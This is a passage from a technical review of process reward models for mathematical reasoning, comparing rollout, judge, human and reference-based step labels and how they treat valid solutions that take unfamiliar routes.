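The adjustment fails when the question is easy but the route is unfamiliar. If the completer solves the question 90% of the time by its usual method but only 10% of the time after the first step of another valid method, the adjusted label for that step is 0.11. The formula divides both routes' success rates by the same number, so it can't remove a difference between them unless both labels reach the cap of 1. A step with no successes in eight rollouts stays at 0 whatever the denominator. Correcting for the route would require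 the completer's success rate on valid solutions of that kind, which nobody knows when labeling the step.

Sun and colleagues use nearly the same ratio but turn it into a yes-or-no label, counting a step as correct only if the ratio exceeds 0.5. This guards against accepting wrong steps that the model later repairs, because one lucky rollout is no longer enough. On easy questions, however, it is more likely than the ordinary hard label to reject valid steps on unfamiliar routes. If the model succeeds 90% of the time from scratch and 40% of the time after a valid step, the ratio is 0.44 and the step counts as wrong, while the ordinary hard label with eight rollouts would accept it 98% of the time. Two other choices may offset this a little. They average over completers from two model families, which helps if one can finish what the other can't, and they select the solutions to each problem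 that resemble each other least.

Ding and colleagues also run rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. If a solution has the right answer and the model is confident on the question, they accept every step without testing. This protects valid solutions that use rare methods, which a weak model might fail to finish from an intermediate step, but it also accepts solutions that are right by luck. The same model writes and completes the solutions, so methods it never uses don't enter the data.

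### Rollouts compared with judges and people

Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared sources of labels directly. They labeled 860,000 solutions by rollouts, had a large language model judge the steps of the same solutions, and trained a scorer on each set of labels. They also trained one scorer on PRM800K's human labels and one on the original Math-Shepherd data. The table shows how these scorers and those from the two correction methods above did on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench. All started from versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

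| Source of the training labels | First error found | Error-free solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Wang and colleagues' data | 7.4% | 93.8% |
| Rollouts, Zhang and colleagues' data | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Model judge, same solutions | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 35.7% | 87.3% |
| Noise-aware labels, Xie and colleagues | 35.8% | 60.5% |
| Difficulty-adjusted labels, Ding and colleagues | 44.2% | 47.8% |
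| Rollouts and judge in agreement, Zhang and colleagues | 55.7% | 85.5% |

The cleanest comparison of rollouts with the model judge uses both to label the same 860,000 solutions, so only the labels differ. The scorer trained on rollout labels rejected 58.7% of the error-free solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels rejected only 2.9%. The rollout-trained scorer also found fewer errors.

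Rollout labels don't always make a scorer too strict. The scorer trained on the Math-Shepherd data accepted nearly every solution, including most of the flawed ones. The choice of completer, solutions and problems evidently matters a lot. These figures also don't distinguish the effect of unfamiliar routes from that of hard questions, since olympiad problems are difficult for a completer by any method.

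The two corrections look better when judged by combined scores than by how often they accept valid solutions. The scorer from Ding and colleagues has an average F1, ProcessBench's main score, of 59.1 across the whole benchmark, compared with 56.5 for the one trained on human labels. It scores higher because it finds more errors, but it accepts only about half of the error-free olympiad solutions.

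Best-of-n selection is even less revealing. When each scorer chose among eight solutions per problem, the scorer trained on Zhang and colleagues' rollout labels was right slightly more often on average (65.9%) than those trained on the judge's labels (65.3%) or human labels (64.9%).

Zhang and colleagues then combined two of the sources, keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was, or agreed that there was none. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter, and a scorer trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The last row of the table shows the scorer they released, which they trained after applying the same filter to a larger set.

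Such a filter probably removes unusual valid solutions more often than usual ones. In an invented example, 10% of the valid solutions take an unusual route. The rollouts pass 98% of the usual solutions and 50% of the unusual ones, and the judge passes 97% and 80%. If the two make their mistakes independently, 95% of the usual solutions pass both, but only 40% of the unusual ones do, so unusual solutions fall from 10% of the valid solutions to about 4.5% of the accepted ones. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the filter keeps some unusual solutions that both have wrongly marked as containing an error.

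This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues don't report which methods the discarded solutions used. Even if it is right, the filter may be worth using, because dropping a valid solution only removes a training example of its method, while marking it as incorrect trains the scorer to reject that method. The released scorer accepts 85.5% of error-free olympiad solutions, about twice as many as the scorer trained on unfiltered rollout labels, but it was also trained on more data.

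Zhang and colleagues found that, on filtered data, hard labels worked much better than soft ones, and that the best cutoff was the most lenient, which counts a step as correct if any of its eight rollouts succeeds. Both findings matter for unfamiliar routes, because the lenient cutoff is the least likely to reject valid steps from which the completer rarely reaches the right answer. If each rollout from a valid step has a 10% chance of success, the step passes 57% of the time, compared with 19% if the rule required two successes.

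Wang and colleagues use the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution, but Zhang and colleagues also found that the last step's score works better for scorers trained on rollouts. An unfamiliar solution is likely to score lowest near the beginning, where the completer has the most left to do, and higher as it nears the answer. Taking the minimum gives the whole solution that low early score. Using the last score avoids this, but it also doesn't penalize early mistakes that happened not to affect the answer.

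### Labels for progress and for information

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose labeling a step by the change it makes:

progress = success rate after the step − success rate before the step

Setlur and colleagues call the model that finishes the solution the prover, and recommend that it differ from the policy, the model whose solutions they want to improve. They train a scorer, called a process advantage verifier, to predict how much progress each step makes toward the answer. The scorer deliberately doesn't measure whether a step is correct, since they argue that a model may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer.

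A valid detour that barely changes the prover's success rate, such as a true remark about multiples of 3 in the counting problem, has progress of about zero. A detour into an unfamiliar method can have negative progress. Suppose the prover succeeds 60% of the time from the bare problem and 20% of the time after a step that sets up Route B. That step is valid but gets −0.4. If the next step makes the remaining subtraction obvious and raises the success rate to 95%, it gets +0.75. Stating the answer adds the last 0.05.

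The three labels add up to 0.4, as would those of any complete, correct solution to this problem, because the intermediate success rates cancel and leave 1 − 0.6. A correct solution that takes an unfamiliar route therefore gets the same total credit as any other, but gets it late. Beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial solutions after each step, may discard the solution before then. Setlur and colleagues add the policy's own success rate to the progress score, which partly protects a detour that the policy itself can finish.

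Progress labels can be fairer than raw success rates once a solution is on an unfamiliar route. Setlur and colleagues describe one step that lowers the chance of success by 5 points from a promising position and another that raises it by 20 points from a poor one. Ranking by success rate keeps the first step and discards the second, while ranking by progress favors the second. In their experiments, beam search was more likely to have a correct solution among its candidates when it used progress scores than when it used success rates alone.

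Choosing the prover is harder. A prover that could finish from any valid step would treat all valid routes alike, but Setlur and colleagues show that a very strong prover gives nearly every step zero progress, because it succeeds whether or not the step helped. A very weak prover does the same because it always fails. They therefore look for a prover whose success rate varies widely across the policy's steps and which doesn't rank those steps very differently from the policy. A prover that can finish Route A but not Route B meets the first condition well, even though its success rate varies because of its own limits. The second condition excludes it only if the policy is good at Route B.

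Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, dispense with most or all of the rollouts. They ask how much a step changes the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, compared with several wrong ones:

score = change in log p(correct answer) − average change in log p(wrong answer)

Here the model only assigns a probability to each candidate answer, with and without the step in view, instead of reasoning its way to an answer. This reduced the number of generated tokens by 98% and the labeling time by 84%. Lee and colleagues then rescale the scores around their median. They state that the method penalises redundant or uninformative steps, and a harmless detour is one. If the median step scores 0.4 with a typical deviation of 0.5, a detour that changes nothing gets a label of about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

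Indirect methods may fare worse. Someone who follows Route B but forgets the final subtraction would answer 40, so 40 is a natural choice for one of the wrong answers. The step that establishes the 40 comes just before the measurement, and it could raise the probability of 40 more than that of 60. In a rollout, the completer could do the subtraction before answering.

Lee and colleagues compared the three kinds of label on the same 80,000 solutions, but did not compare them on different routes. On all four parts of ProcessBench, the scorer trained on information found more errors than the one trained on rollouts but accepted fewer error-free solutions. On competition problems from MATH, it accepted 62.8% of error-free solutions, compared with 76.8% for the scorer trained on rollouts. Its average F1 was higher, at 34.6 against 27.7. They chose the score cutoff with the best F1 for each dataset,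 so the cutoff rather than the labels may explain some of the difference in acceptance. A scorer trained on labels that combined success rates with progress had an average F1 of 36.6. On three of the four parts, it found more errors and accepted more error-free solutions than the one trained on rollouts alone.

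## Trained step scorers on unfamiliar reasoning

Human and automatic labels both serve as training data for models that score unlabeled steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual kind of scorer discriminative. This scorer reads the problem and the solution so far and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for the latest step. Training pushes that number toward 1 for steps labeled correct and toward 0 for the others. The scorer outputs no explanation, so its score for a valid step that uses a rare method depends on how well it generalizes from its training data.

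### Combining step scores

To rank whole solutions, a program has to combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues defined a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, which they calculated by multiplying the step scores. Other projects use the lowest score, the average, or the last step's score. The table applies all four rules to three invented solutions.

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
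|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps at 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 12 steps at 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 11 steps at 0.95, an early one at 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The first two solutions are equally sound at every step, but the longer one has a far lower product, so a valid 12-step route can score below a 5-step route on length alone. Layout also affects the score. Merging the 12 steps into 6, with each still scoring 0.95, would raise the product from 0.54 to 0.74. The length penalty shrinks when the scorer is more confident. At 0.99 per step, the product is 0.95 for 5 steps and 0.89 for 12.

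The minimum removes the length effect only if valid steps all get the same score. Real scores vary, and a longer solution gives the scorer more chances for error. If it gives 3% of valid steps a wrongly low score, independently of one another, the minimum will be too low for 14% of valid 5-step solutions and 31% of valid 12-step ones. The mean doesn't favor short solutions in this way, but the fatal mistake in the third row barely lowers it.

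The rule for combining step scores should depend on what the scores estimate. Zhang and colleagues argue against multiplying scores learned from rollouts, because each score already estimates the chance of eventual success and the estimates depend on one another. For scorers trained on human or model-judge labels, they found that the product and the minimum worked better than the last score.

Nikulkov (2026) argues in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that any mid-solution score that predicts the final reward depends on who or what continues the solution, and doesn't measure the "intrinsic prefix quality" of the steps already written. A scorer trained on a fixed dataset learns from the continuations in that dataset. If solutions there that opened with an unusual method mostly failed, the scorer will tend to give a valid opening of that kind a low score.

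Some step scorers' ratings depend less on the derivation than their design suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that four open scorers gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Ranking solutions by their lowest step score then often amounts to checking the answer, which is fairer to unusual derivations but defeats the purpose of scoring steps.

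### Changes of wording and length

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, tested whether a step's length affects its score. They lengthened steps by duplication or wordier phrasing without changing the mathematics, and the longer versions consistently scored higher. A derivation written as many short steps can therefore score lower both because its steps are short and because multiplying the step scores penalizes having many of them.

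The correction subtracts both a penalty proportional to the step's length and a learned estimate of the remaining length bias. When the corrected scorer chose among 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, average accuracy rose from 57.9% to 61.5% and the chosen solutions were about 40% shorter. The penalty could still hurt a method that needs a long step, for instance to prove an auxiliary result.

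*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found much less sensitivity to wording. They rephrased ProcessBench solutions and made them wordier or terser, and the score changed by less than 0.1 for the vast majority. The two results are compatible because *Reward Under Attack* measured one score per solution (the last or the lowest), while *CoLD* measured individual steps. Even a change of less than 0.1 can reorder candidates with close scores.

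Both experiments changed the wording but kept the chain of ideas, so a scorer could pass both and still reject every solution by Route B.

### Alternative solutions, harder problems and self-correction

*PRMBench* comes closer to testing different routes. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, write new solutions to problems that already had a correct solution, and kept 165 correct ones. On these, 14 open step scorers averaged 95.3 out of 100, ranging from 86.1 to 99.8. Human graders scored 96.2.

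These scores are encouraging but inconclusive. Song and colleagues didn't sort the solutions by method, so many may use the same method as the original. The solutions also contain no errors, so a scorer can do well on this test by accepting everything. The top performer, with 99.8, recognised only 13% of the wrong steps elsewhere in the benchmark. Leniency doesn't fully explain the high scores, though, because the best open scorer overall, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 99.4.

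*PRMBench* and the other tests of step scorers described here don't separate valid solutions by method, so they can't show whether a scorer rejects valid work more often when the method is rare.

Scorers' results on harder problems give indirect evidence of how they handle unfamiliar reasoning. In Zhang and colleagues' ProcessBench results, Skywork-PRM-7B accepts 82.9% of error-free solutions to grade-school problems but only 31.9% of those to olympiad problems. Another open scorer, RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, falls from 99.0% to 43.1%, while the 7-billion-parameter scorer that Zhang and colleagues released falls only from 96.4% to 85.5%. Unfamiliar methods may explain part of the decline, but olympiad solutions also tend to involve harder inferences and more steps, and rejecting a single step is enough to fail a solution.

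Self-correction also departs from the usual training data. Reasoning models often switch from one method to another after detecting a mistake. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one in which every step was correct and one in which each solution contained a mistake that it later corrected.

| Scorer | Accepted, no mistakes | Accepted, mistake corrected |
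|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Whether the extra rejections are errors depends on the standard. The task in ProcessBench is to find the first wrong step, so a scorer should flag a mistake even if the solution later corrects it. But if the standard is whether the final argument holds, these are false rejections. They would affect anyone who tries the usual method, gets it wrong and then solves the problem by an unusual one.

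*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains why the ordinary rules for combining step scores fail here. These rules treat a chain of reasoning as correct only if every step is correct, but a later step can repair an earlier one. The paper suggests representing a solution as a graph in which later steps can change or delete earlier ones. An abandoned start could then be removed instead of counting against the finished argument.

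Yang and colleagues instead changed the rule for labeling steps. A step that builds on a mistake counts as wrong, but one that corrects the mistake or begins a new, error-free approach counts as correct. A reasoning model labeled steps under this rule, and they trained a scorer on those labels. On their test of 800 long solutions, the scorer rejected 19% of correct steps, compared with 62% for the Math-Shepherd scorer and 65% for Skywork's. The Qwen scorer rejected only 3% of correct steps, but more than a third of the steps it accepted were wrong, compared with 15% for the new scorer.

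### Scorers that write out a check

Some scorers write a critique of the step before giving a verdict. The survey by Zheng and colleagues calls these generative, and notes that the score is often the probability the model gives to "yes" rather than "no" after the critique. This ought to help with unusual steps, because the scorer can work through an inference it doesn't recognise. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, compare both kinds on *PRMBench*:

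| Scorer | Output | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Number only | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | Number only | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | Written check first | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GenPRM-7B | Written check first | 52.3% | 73.9% |

The scorers that write before scoring catch more errors but also reject more correct steps, and GenPRM rejects nearly half of all correct steps. The last column needs some caution because about a quarter of *PRMBench*'s test cases concern redundant or circular steps, which the benchmark counts as wrong even when they are true. A scorer can therefore improve its figure by penalising harmless steps.

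A stronger reasoner can reduce both errors at once. When Zhang and colleagues tested general language models as judges, OpenAI's o1-mini accepted 95.6% of error-free olympiad solutions and found the first error in 80.2% of flawed ones. QwQ-32B-Preview, which also reasons at length, accepted 54.6% and found the first error in 61.4%. Both models date from 2024, so current judges may do considerably better.

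A judge could also favor a solution because its text is highly probable under the judge's own model, or because it resembles what the judge would write. Either tendency would put rare methods at a disadvantage. The mathematical results above test this only weakly. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 100 on *PRMBench*'s QwQ-written solutions, but so did several other judges, including one built on Llama, so its perfect score isn't evidence that it favors its own work.

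ProcessBench's solutions come from Qwen and Llama models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct accepted over 90% of the error-free olympiad solutions, while GPT-4o accepted 58.4%. This gap is consistent with a preference for familiar text, but o1-mini, which belongs to neither family, also had a high acceptance rate, and QwQ, a Qwen model, had a low one. A proper test would compare equally valid solutions that take the same route but differ in the probability the judge assigns to their text, then repeat the comparison with solutions that take different routes.

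### Scorers trained without labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, train a step scorer without human labels or known answers. They show a language model a solution and read off the probability it gives to a "+" or a "−" after each step. For each possible location of the first error, they add up logarithms:

score(first error at step j) = log P(−) at step j + the sum of log P(+) over the earlier steps

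The score for "no error" is the sum of log P(+) over all steps. Suppose the model gives three steps "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. "No error" then has probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43, and the best alternative, an error at step 2, has 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If step 2 used an unfamiliar method and got a "+" probability of only 0.4, "no error" would fall to 0.29 and "error at step 2" would rise to 0.54.

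The formula uses the probability of the label, not of the step's text, so it doesn't directly penalise a step for being unexpected. The model may still give a valid step a low score because the method was rare in its training data. Gadetsky and colleagues say that scores of this kind measure consistency with what a model learned in pretraining.

Results improve when about 13 solutions are placed in one prompt, so that the earlier solutions and their proposed labels serve as examples for the later ones. A scorer is then trained to propose error locations that get a high joint score. The training needs a penalty because the joint score could otherwise favor giving every solution the same label, such as "no error". The prompt also requires every step after a mistake to be marked wrong, which leaves no credit for recovery.

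The trained scorer accepted 89% of error-free grade-school solutions but only 55% of error-free olympiad ones. The same language model, judging solutions one at a time, did worse, accepting 75% and 46%. But when the trained scorer chose the best of eight solutions, it averaged 60.1% accuracy, about the same as nine supervised scorers, which ranged from 60.0% to 60.8%. A scorer can evidently reject nearly half of the valid solutions to hard problems and still look competitive on a test that only requires picking one good solution.

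### Whether false acceptances do more harm

Agrawal and colleagues argue that developers should worry more about false acceptances. If a scorer rejects a good step, the system has to explore further, but if it accepts a bad one, the system may follow it to a wrong answer. They support this with a theorem about best-of-n selection with a scorer that only accepts or rejects. Let p be the share of sampled solutions that are valid, α the false-acceptance rate and β the false-rejection rate. As n grows, the chance of choosing a valid solution approaches:

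p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

Any false acceptances keep this limit below 1, however many solutions the system samples, even if there are no false rejections (β = 0). With no false acceptances (α = 0), the limit is 1 for every β below 1, so false rejections only increase the number of samples needed.

The theorem covers each type of error with the other set to zero. When both occur, false rejections also lower the limit, because they remove valid solutions from the accepted pool but leave invalid ones in. With p = 0.2 and α = 0.3, the limit is 45% if the scorer rejects no valid solutions and 29% if it rejects half of them.

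The theorem also assumes independent samples and a single false-rejection rate for all valid solutions. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts, always by the same unusual method, and the scorer makes no false acceptances. With 64 samples, a perfect scorer accepts at least one valid solution 73% of the time. A scorer that rejects 95% of solutions by that method does so only 6% of the time, and would need about 1,290 samples to match the perfect scorer. If it rejects them all, more samples don't help. This case is realistic, because a trained scorer will probably give similar scores to solutions that share a method.

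The argument is much stronger when the model can also reach the answer by a usual route, because the system still finds that solution and rejecting the unusual one reduces variety but not accuracy.

PRISM, a training method proposed by Agrawal and colleagues, trains a scorer on pairs of steps that could follow the same partial solution. It rewards the scorer for rating the correct step above the wrong one. The pairs never contain two valid steps, so PRISM does not explicitly train the scorer to treat two valid routes alike.

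PRM800K's labels yielded about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the researchers took later steps from the same solution and treated them as wrong continuations at an earlier point, which brought the total to about 220,000. They acknowledge that such a step may be mathematically valid but premature. In Route B of the counting problem, "40 numbers are divisible by neither 2 nor 5" could become a wrong continuation because it skips the count of 4 per block of ten. But a terse writer, or someone who reached the 40 by a different argument, might write the same step.

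On *PRMBench*, PRISM reduced the Qwen scorer's false acceptances from 69% to 47% of wrong steps and raised its false rejections from 4% to 13% of correct ones. Its score on the alternative solutions by QwQ fell only from 99.7 to 98.7. The cost is clearer for whole solutions to hard problems. On ProcessBench's olympiad problems, the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer found the first error rose from 54.6% to 58.5%, but the share of error-free solutions it accepted fell from 85.5% to 72.6%. (The paper's column headings for these figures appear to be swapped, judging by Zhang and colleagues' results for the same scorer.)

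PRISM nevertheless improved accuracy in every best-of-n and guided-search setting that Agrawal and colleagues tested. This supports the trade when the goal is average accuracy, but they didn't record which methods the discarded solutions used.

### Search guided by step scores

Best-of-n applies the scorer only to finished solutions, while beam search uses it to rate each proposed next step. Ordinary beam search doesn't return to a branch it has dropped, so wrongly rejecting a valid step can permanently rule out the derivation it belongs to.

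A small, consistent difference in scores is enough to eliminate a route from the search. For example, 8 of 16 first steps might open Route A and score 0.9, while the other 8 open Route B and score 0.7. If the program keeps the best four, all four follow Route A, even though a score of 0.7 also indicates that a step is probably correct. Best-of-n would at least have completed the Route B solutions, which might have scored higher near the end.

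Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) divides the candidates among separate trees and compares scores only within each tree. If the same 16 first steps are divided at random among four trees that each keep one, Route B survives only in a tree where all four candidates open it. If each candidate is equally likely to open either route, the chance that Route B survives in at least one tree is about 23%. With 64 trees of the same size, it is 98%. Separate trees therefore protect a rejected route mainly when there are many of them, or when the program starts each tree from a different method.

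Gadetsky and colleagues found that, with up to 256 candidates, DVTS beat best-of-n by 2.8 percentage points for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and by 1.5 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It did worse for larger models. They measured final accuracy, so the gains don't show whether the separate trees contained different routes or only different wordings.

Low-scoring routes can also contribute to the final choice. In their search experiments, Agrawal and colleagues added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. If five Route A solutions score 0.9 each and three Route B solutions score 0.4 each, their shared answer, 60, gets 5.7 points, 1.2 of them from Route B. The unusual solutions help select the right answer, but a system that had to return one full derivation would still return Route A.

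## Comparing steps with a reference solution

A grader that compares solutions with a reference lists the reference's steps or intermediate results, looks for each one in the candidate solution by number or by meaning, and reports the share it finds:

coverage = reference steps found in the candidate / all reference steps

A reference makes automatic judging easier because the judge only has to look for given results and doesn't need to solve the problem. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) notes that language-model judges agree with experts mainly on questions they can answer themselves, unless they have a correct reference.

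Comparing steps with a reference can go wrong in the counting problem. If Route A is the reference, the grader looks for four milestones, or intermediate results: 50 multiples of 2, 20 multiples of 5, 10 multiples of 10, and the answer, 60.

| Solution | Valid | Coverage by number | Coverage by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | Yes | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Route B | Yes | 1/4 or 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Route C, with the list written out | Yes | 4/4 | 1/4 |
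| 50 even numbers plus "10 multiples of 5" | No | 3/4 | 2/4 |

Route B shares only the answer with the reference, although number matching may also credit it with the 10 by accident, because ten blocks appear in it. Route C gets full marks from number matching, also by accident, because 10, 20, 50 and 60 all appear in its list of divisible numbers. The miscount in the last row, which happens to reach 60, scores higher than Route B under both kinds of matching, so any pass mark that accepts Route B also accepts the miscount.

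### Adding more references

If Route B were the reference, with milestones of 4, 40 and 60, Route A would lose credit instead, scoring 1/3. An obvious remedy is to keep both references and grade each candidate against the one that fits it better.

*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) applies this remedy in STEPSTEM, a set of 283 graduate-level problems in science, engineering and mathematics that combine text with diagrams. Of these problems, 72 have a second reference solution and 14 have a third. Experts looked for alternative strategies themselves and had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 propose others. They kept an alternative only if it was correct and substantially different from the existing references.

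STEPSTEM's grader compares a candidate solution with each reference in two ways. One is to align their steps in order. A small language model estimates how similar each written step is to each reference step, and dynamic programming then pairs the steps by building the best overall alignment from the best partial ones. The alignment can skip steps but can't reorder them, so if the candidate's third step matches the reference's fifth, its fourth can't match the reference's second. The grader matches pictures separately, by comparing image regions.

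The other comparison ignores order. A language model receives the reference's key points and marks each as present or absent anywhere in the candidate. The grader then combines the two results with equal weight:

combined score = √((alignment² + coverage²) / 2)

It does this for every reference and keeps the highest combined score.

The researchers also looked at the lowest scores and found that the same solution can score very differently depending on the reference. They concluded that a single reference may unfairly penalise valid solutions with a different structure. One problem asks for the angular momentum of two masses rotating about a point. One reference adds up each mass's contribution directly, while the other uses the inertia tensor, a matrix that describes how the mass is distributed. A correct solution by GPT-5.4, working with an image generator, fitted the direct calculation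 better and scored 0.65. A correct solution by Gemini 3.1 Pro fitted the inertia tensor better and scored 0.70. With only one reference, one of these solutions would have scored lower.

This is direct evidence that the choice of reference affects the score. But the comparison of highest and lowest scores includes solutions with wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often a valid solution would fall below a given pass mark.

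Taking the best score helps only if someone has written the matching reference. In STEPSTEM, 211 of the 283 problems have only one reference, including 29 of the 30 in mathematics. Experts are also likely to miss some routes, as happened with the human solutions that Yang and colleagues collected. A solution that starts along one reference and finishes along another loses credit too, because the grader compares it with each reference separately. Each added reference also gives a wrong solution another chance to match.

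Comparison is also harder when valid steps come in a different order. Suppose a student follows Route A but counts the multiples of 5 before the even numbers. An alignment that must match steps in order will find only three of the four milestones, although STEPSTEM's order-free comparison would still find all four.

The human check of STEPSTEM's scores used a stricter rule about order than the automatic grader did. Three experts read four models' solutions to 20 problems and counted how many of the reference's steps each solution covered, starting from the first step and following the intended order. Taken literally, this rule gives the reordered Route A 1/4 and Route B 0. The researchers report good qualitative agreement between the experts and the automatic scores. But both relied on the same references, so their agreement can't show that the scores are fair to routes missing from those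 references.

### Low scores behind correct answers

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, wrote a "minimal reasoning skeleton" for each of 150 problems. A skeleton is a list of 2 to 10 assertions that they consider necessary for a correct solution. Human annotators scored solutions out of 10, with up to 7 points for the reasoning:

process score = 7 × M / N

N is the number of steps in the skeleton, and M is the number that the solution covers. A correct answer adds 3 points. Annotators could also deduct up to one point each for redundancy, an early error and a lack of rigor.

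The answer is the only milestone that every correct solution to the counting problem must contain. With Route A as the skeleton, Route B gets 1.75 points for its reasoning and 3 for its answer, or 4.75 in total. A student who follows Route A but works out 50 + 20 − 10 as 50 gets 5.25 points for covering three of the four steps and loses 0.25 because the first error comes at the last step. That leaves 5 points, more than Route B gets, even though the student's answer is wrong.

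A skeleton can avoid much of this by being general. One published example is for a puzzle where players combine six numbers to reach a target and earn more points for multiplying and dividing than for adding and subtracting. The skeleton's steps are to treat the puzzle as a choice of operations, prefer those that earn more points, compare the possible combinations and check the result. Most strategies would include these steps, but someone who tried every combination would have no reason to prefer any operation.

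For their main results, Zheng and colleagues used a different, automatic score. Gemini 3 Pro checks each step of a solution against the skeleton, and the starting score is 10 times the share of steps it accepts. The program then makes two deductions, one for an early error and one for differing in length from the reference. If a solution has N steps and the reference has L, the length penalty is:

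penalty = 4r × e^r, where r = |N − L| / L

The length penalty is 1.5 times as large for solutions shorter than the reference, and its maximum is 3 points. An error-free six-step solution with a four-step reference has r = 0.5 and loses all 3 points. The penalty for an early error can reach 5 points. If the judge wrongly rejected the first of those six steps and applied the full 5-point penalty, the score would fall from 7 to 0.3.

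Fourteen models wrote 2,100 solutions, of which 996 had correct answers. The automatic scores of these 996 solutions form two peaks, and 66 solutions (6.6%) scored 3 or lower. Zheng and colleagues call these 66 "lucky guesses". Some probably are, because correct answers often rest on flawed reasoning. But a valid route that isn't in the skeleton could score as low, and so could a sound solution that the judge misread at the first step. The length penalty could create a second peak by itself, since error-free solutions of the reference's length score 10 and those at least 1.5 times as long score 7. To find out how many of the 66 were lucky guesses, someone would have to check them for errors without using the skeleton.

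Another of the paper's results suggests that other routes are part of the explanation. The researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro judge solutions using only the problem and the final answer, without the skeleton. Its agreement with the human scores, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.608, compared with 0.436 for the automatic score based on the skeleton, even though the human scores themselves reward coverage of the skeleton. The two deductions probably don't account for the difference, since adding them to the judge without the skeleton slightly raised its correlation with the human scores, from 0.637 to 0.642. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this judge, like people, is better at recognising valid solutions that depart from the skeleton. They didn't sort the solutions by route, so the evidence is indirect.

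### Milestones in any order

Graders can deal with differences in order more easily than with differences in route. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals in RLHF*, did so for logic puzzles built from syllogisms, arguments that join two statements through a shared term. Given "A is B", "B is C" and "C is D", a solver has to show that A is D. One solver may first derive "A is C" and another "B is D". The grader looks for neither statement. It counts how many of the linking terms, here B and C, the solver has eliminated:

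step score = linking terms eliminated / all linking terms

Both solvers end with 2/2, and one who stops at "A is C" gets 1/2. The method works because Li and colleagues build each puzzle backwards from its conclusion and add one linking term at a time, so their program can list the terms a proof has to eliminate. They also add distracting statements at random. If one of these were "A is C", a solver could reach the conclusion without ever using B, and this valid shortcut would score only 1/2.

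Li and colleagues used the scores to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When trained on both step scores and final results, 69.8% of the model's conclusions on their puzzles were correct, compared with 66.1% when trained on results alone. On five other logic datasets, the averages were 49.1% and 44.5%. Some of the improvement may come from having more training data, because adding step scores nearly doubled the number of training pairs, from 8,000 to 15,000.

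Gull and colleagues tried to allow for different step orders and different routes in engineering problems. The October 2026 version of their benchmark, EngTrace, has 150 templates, programs that generate a problem and every intermediate quantity, or milestone, in a reference solution. The grader counts a milestone as reached if its value appears anywhere in the candidate solution, to within 0.5% after allowing for units. If the grader can't find the value, a language model reads the solution and labels the milestone "reached", "not needed" or "missing". "Not needed" means that the solution gets a correct result by a valid route that doesn't include that quantity.

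Gull and colleagues compared six grader designs on 300 solutions by five models. Three experts had labeled every step and milestone in each solution.

- Two designs paired the candidate's steps with reference steps and sent some of the unmatched steps to a panel of judge models. Replacing judges from the same families as the tested models with outside judges barely changed the score (0.379 and 0.378).
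- Another design used process reward models. When the best of them flagged a step as wrong, it was right 54% of the time overall but only 25% of the time in solutions with correct answers.
- Milestone matching by itself had an F1 of 0.926 against the experts' milestone labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of credited milestones that deserved credit) and recall (the share of deserving milestones that got it).
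- Milestone matching plus a program that recalculates displayed arithmetic also caught some calculation errors. Of the steps the program flagged, 87% were wrong, but it found only 32% of all wrong steps.
- Milestone matching plus the language-model judge agreed best with the experts' milestone labels, with an F1 of 0.958 and a recall of 98.9%.

The final version combines the milestone matching, the arithmetic program and the judge with other checks. Its high F1 shows that the grader accurately identifies which reference quantities a solution contains. The score doesn't measure whether a valid solution needs to contain them, as one of the paper's own examples illustrates.

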